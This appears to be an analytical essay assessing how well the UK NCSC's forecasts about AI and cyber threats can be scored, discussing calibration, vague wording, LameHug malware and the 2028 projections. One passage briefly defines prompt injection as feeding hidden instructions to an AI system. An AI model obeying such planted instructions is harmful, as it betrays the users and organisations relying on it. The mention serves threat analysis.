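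A score of 0.49 on this one forecast wouldn't show that NCSC's analysts are badly calibrated, because events that well-calibrated analysts rate at 30% still happen about 30% of the time. If such analysts rated ten independent events at 30%, six or more would happen only about 5% of the time, so seeing that many would be reason to start doubting the ratings. The 2024 and 2025 editions contain two judgements with the word "unlikely", far too few for such a test. Government analysts as a profession must make enough forecasts to run one, if someone pooled them.

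Suppose NCSC says something will "almost certainly" happen, meaning a 97% chance, when the real chance is only 70%. A failed projection would be good evidence of overconfidence, because failure is ten times as likely at 70% as at 97%, but a successful one would be weak evidence of skill, because success is likely at either probability.

Five of the six key judgements in the 2025 edition contain the words "almost certainly". Some of these are nearly impossible to get wrong, such as the judgement that insufficient cyber security will increase attackers' opportunities to misuse AI. Another is that keeping pace with frontier AI will be critical to resilience "for the decade to come", which nobody can score until the mid-2030s. A correct judgement made at 97% confidence adds only 0.0009 to the total error, so an analyst could earn a very good average from judgements like these without knowing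 much about AI. A fair scorecard should therefore give most weight to forecasts that had a real chance of being wrong.

### Existing methods or new ones

The NCSC thought it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques, "rather than creating novel threat vectors". A year and a half later, this projection looks right. According to techUK, none of the AI use the agency had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. The American and Canadian agencies also found familiar techniques in the cases they described.

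NCSC is partly assessing its own forecast here, and it hasn't defined what counts as a new class. One possible counterexample is LameHug, malware that Ukrainian authorities linked to the Russian group APT28. ITPro reports that it used a language model to generate its attack commands. Malware that gets its instructions from a model is unusual, but if the commands do ordinary things, such as copying files, most analysts would call it a better version of an old method. The forecast holds if a class is defined by what an attack does, but LameHug and the agentic frameworks would seriously challenge it if the definition also included how an attack is run.

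The 2025 edition also contains a forecast that seems to contradict "no novel threat vectors". NCSC judged that attackers would almost certainly exploit the AI systems that organisations were installing, for example through prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds hidden instructions to an AI system. It called this an "additional threat vector". The two judgements are compatible because this vector comes from victims' use of AI, not attackers'. Still, someone who had read only the summary could easily mark the "no novel threat vectors" forecast wrong after a large prompt injection attack.

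### "Months"

The "months" warning from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies did well as a forecast about models. Within six months, two models had solved Zero Energy, contrary to AISI's prediction. This is close to a direct test of whether models would exceed expectations, although the agencies had written about the industry's expectations and AISI is a government institute.

NCSC deserves some credit for its earlier warning that technical surprise was "likely", meaning a probability of 55% to 75%. That range looks a bit low after Mythos and GPT-5.5, but one correct forecast can't show that it was. NCSC also gave no date, so the warning could not have been proved wrong.

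The agencies' forecast of "months" is very hard to score as a prediction about harm, because they never specified an attack, a victim or an amount of damage. The rise in attacks with agentic frameworks that NCSC saw from September fits the forecast, but an autumn without that rise wouldn't have contradicted it.

### The forecasts to 2028

It is too early to score the forecasts to 2028. Ransomware attacks on organisations that deliver essential services already happen in Britain. In 2024, the attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, forced hospitals to postpone 10,152 appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Another attack of that kind by the end of 2028 would be no surprise, so the forecast's accuracy depends on whether such an attack uses "AI-powered malware". A state-linked group already has malware, LameHug, that would meet even a demanding definition of that term.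 For the forecast to be confirmed, criminals would have to adopt something similar and investigators would have to find it.

The wording in the press will cause trouble for anyone who scores the other 2028 judgements from news reports.

| Account | What has to happen by 2028 | How hard it is to fulfil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| techUK | States "will be able to use AI" in cyber operations | Already true |
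| Eastern Eye | Russia and China use AI "more routinely" | Any increase would do |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Russia and China "will routinely use AI" | Needs a threshold for "routinely" |

ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers adapt and retrain open-source models to suit their intelligence needs, which is evidence that the weakest version of the projection is already true. Such retraining suggests regular use, so even the version in Infosecurity Magazine may be close to true for Russia.

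The forecast about legacy technology also requires a decision about what counts as evidence. Eastern Eye reported that the October attacks on French supermarkets drove some refrigeration units above 50°C, and that a second wave of suspected attacks followed in several European countries in November. A British case would fit the part of the forecast about old equipment in critical infrastructure, which includes food, but it would count as evidence only if investigators could also show that the attackers used AI and exploited an already known flaw.

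According to an expert quoted by ITPro, NCSC also judges that China likely has the intent to use AI in attacks against critical services and is best placed to do so. An attack would confirm the intent, but the absence of one would not rule it out, since China could be waiting.

Horne's November warning of an unprecedented rise in incidents "in the coming months" has no end date, and the low 2026 count of 80 makes it easier to fulfil than it sounds. The largest rise in the published series was 115 nationally significant incidents, from 89 to 204. A rise from 80 to 196 next year would be larger, but the total would still be lower than in 2025. Horne may have meant all incidents, including the many that go unreported, in which case the official counts can't be used to test the warning.

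### Outside verdicts on the forecasts

After the May 2025 edition came out, ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, wrote that the security community had seen "many of the NCSC's predictions come true". It didn't name any of those predictions or give evidence, and the two-year period of the main 2024 forecast hadn't ended.

The same article changed two of the new judgements. NCSC thought a digital divide between well-defended and vulnerable systems almost certain, but ISMS.online wrote that one "may grow". NCSC saw a less than 50% chance that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, and only if defences lagged. The article reported that skilled attackers will make those systems more vulnerable by 2027, without giving the odds or the condition. A reviewer who relied on the article would give NCSC too little credit for the divide, and could fault it for a forecast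 about critical systems that it never made.

POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, quoted the 2025 judgement about more effective and efficient intrusions to describe the threat and explain why AI makes resilience harder. It didn't compare the judgement with later attacks. It also cited AISI's test of Mythos, which is evidence that a model could carry out attacks, but the judgement was about what attackers would do with such models.

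NCSC can assess its own forecasts better than any outsider can, because it knows what its analysts meant by "days", whether it regraded incidents in 2026, and which judgements rested on classified reports. It could publish an assessment of each forecast without revealing those reports. Outsiders would still have to trust the agency's assessments, but they could check the definitions it used.
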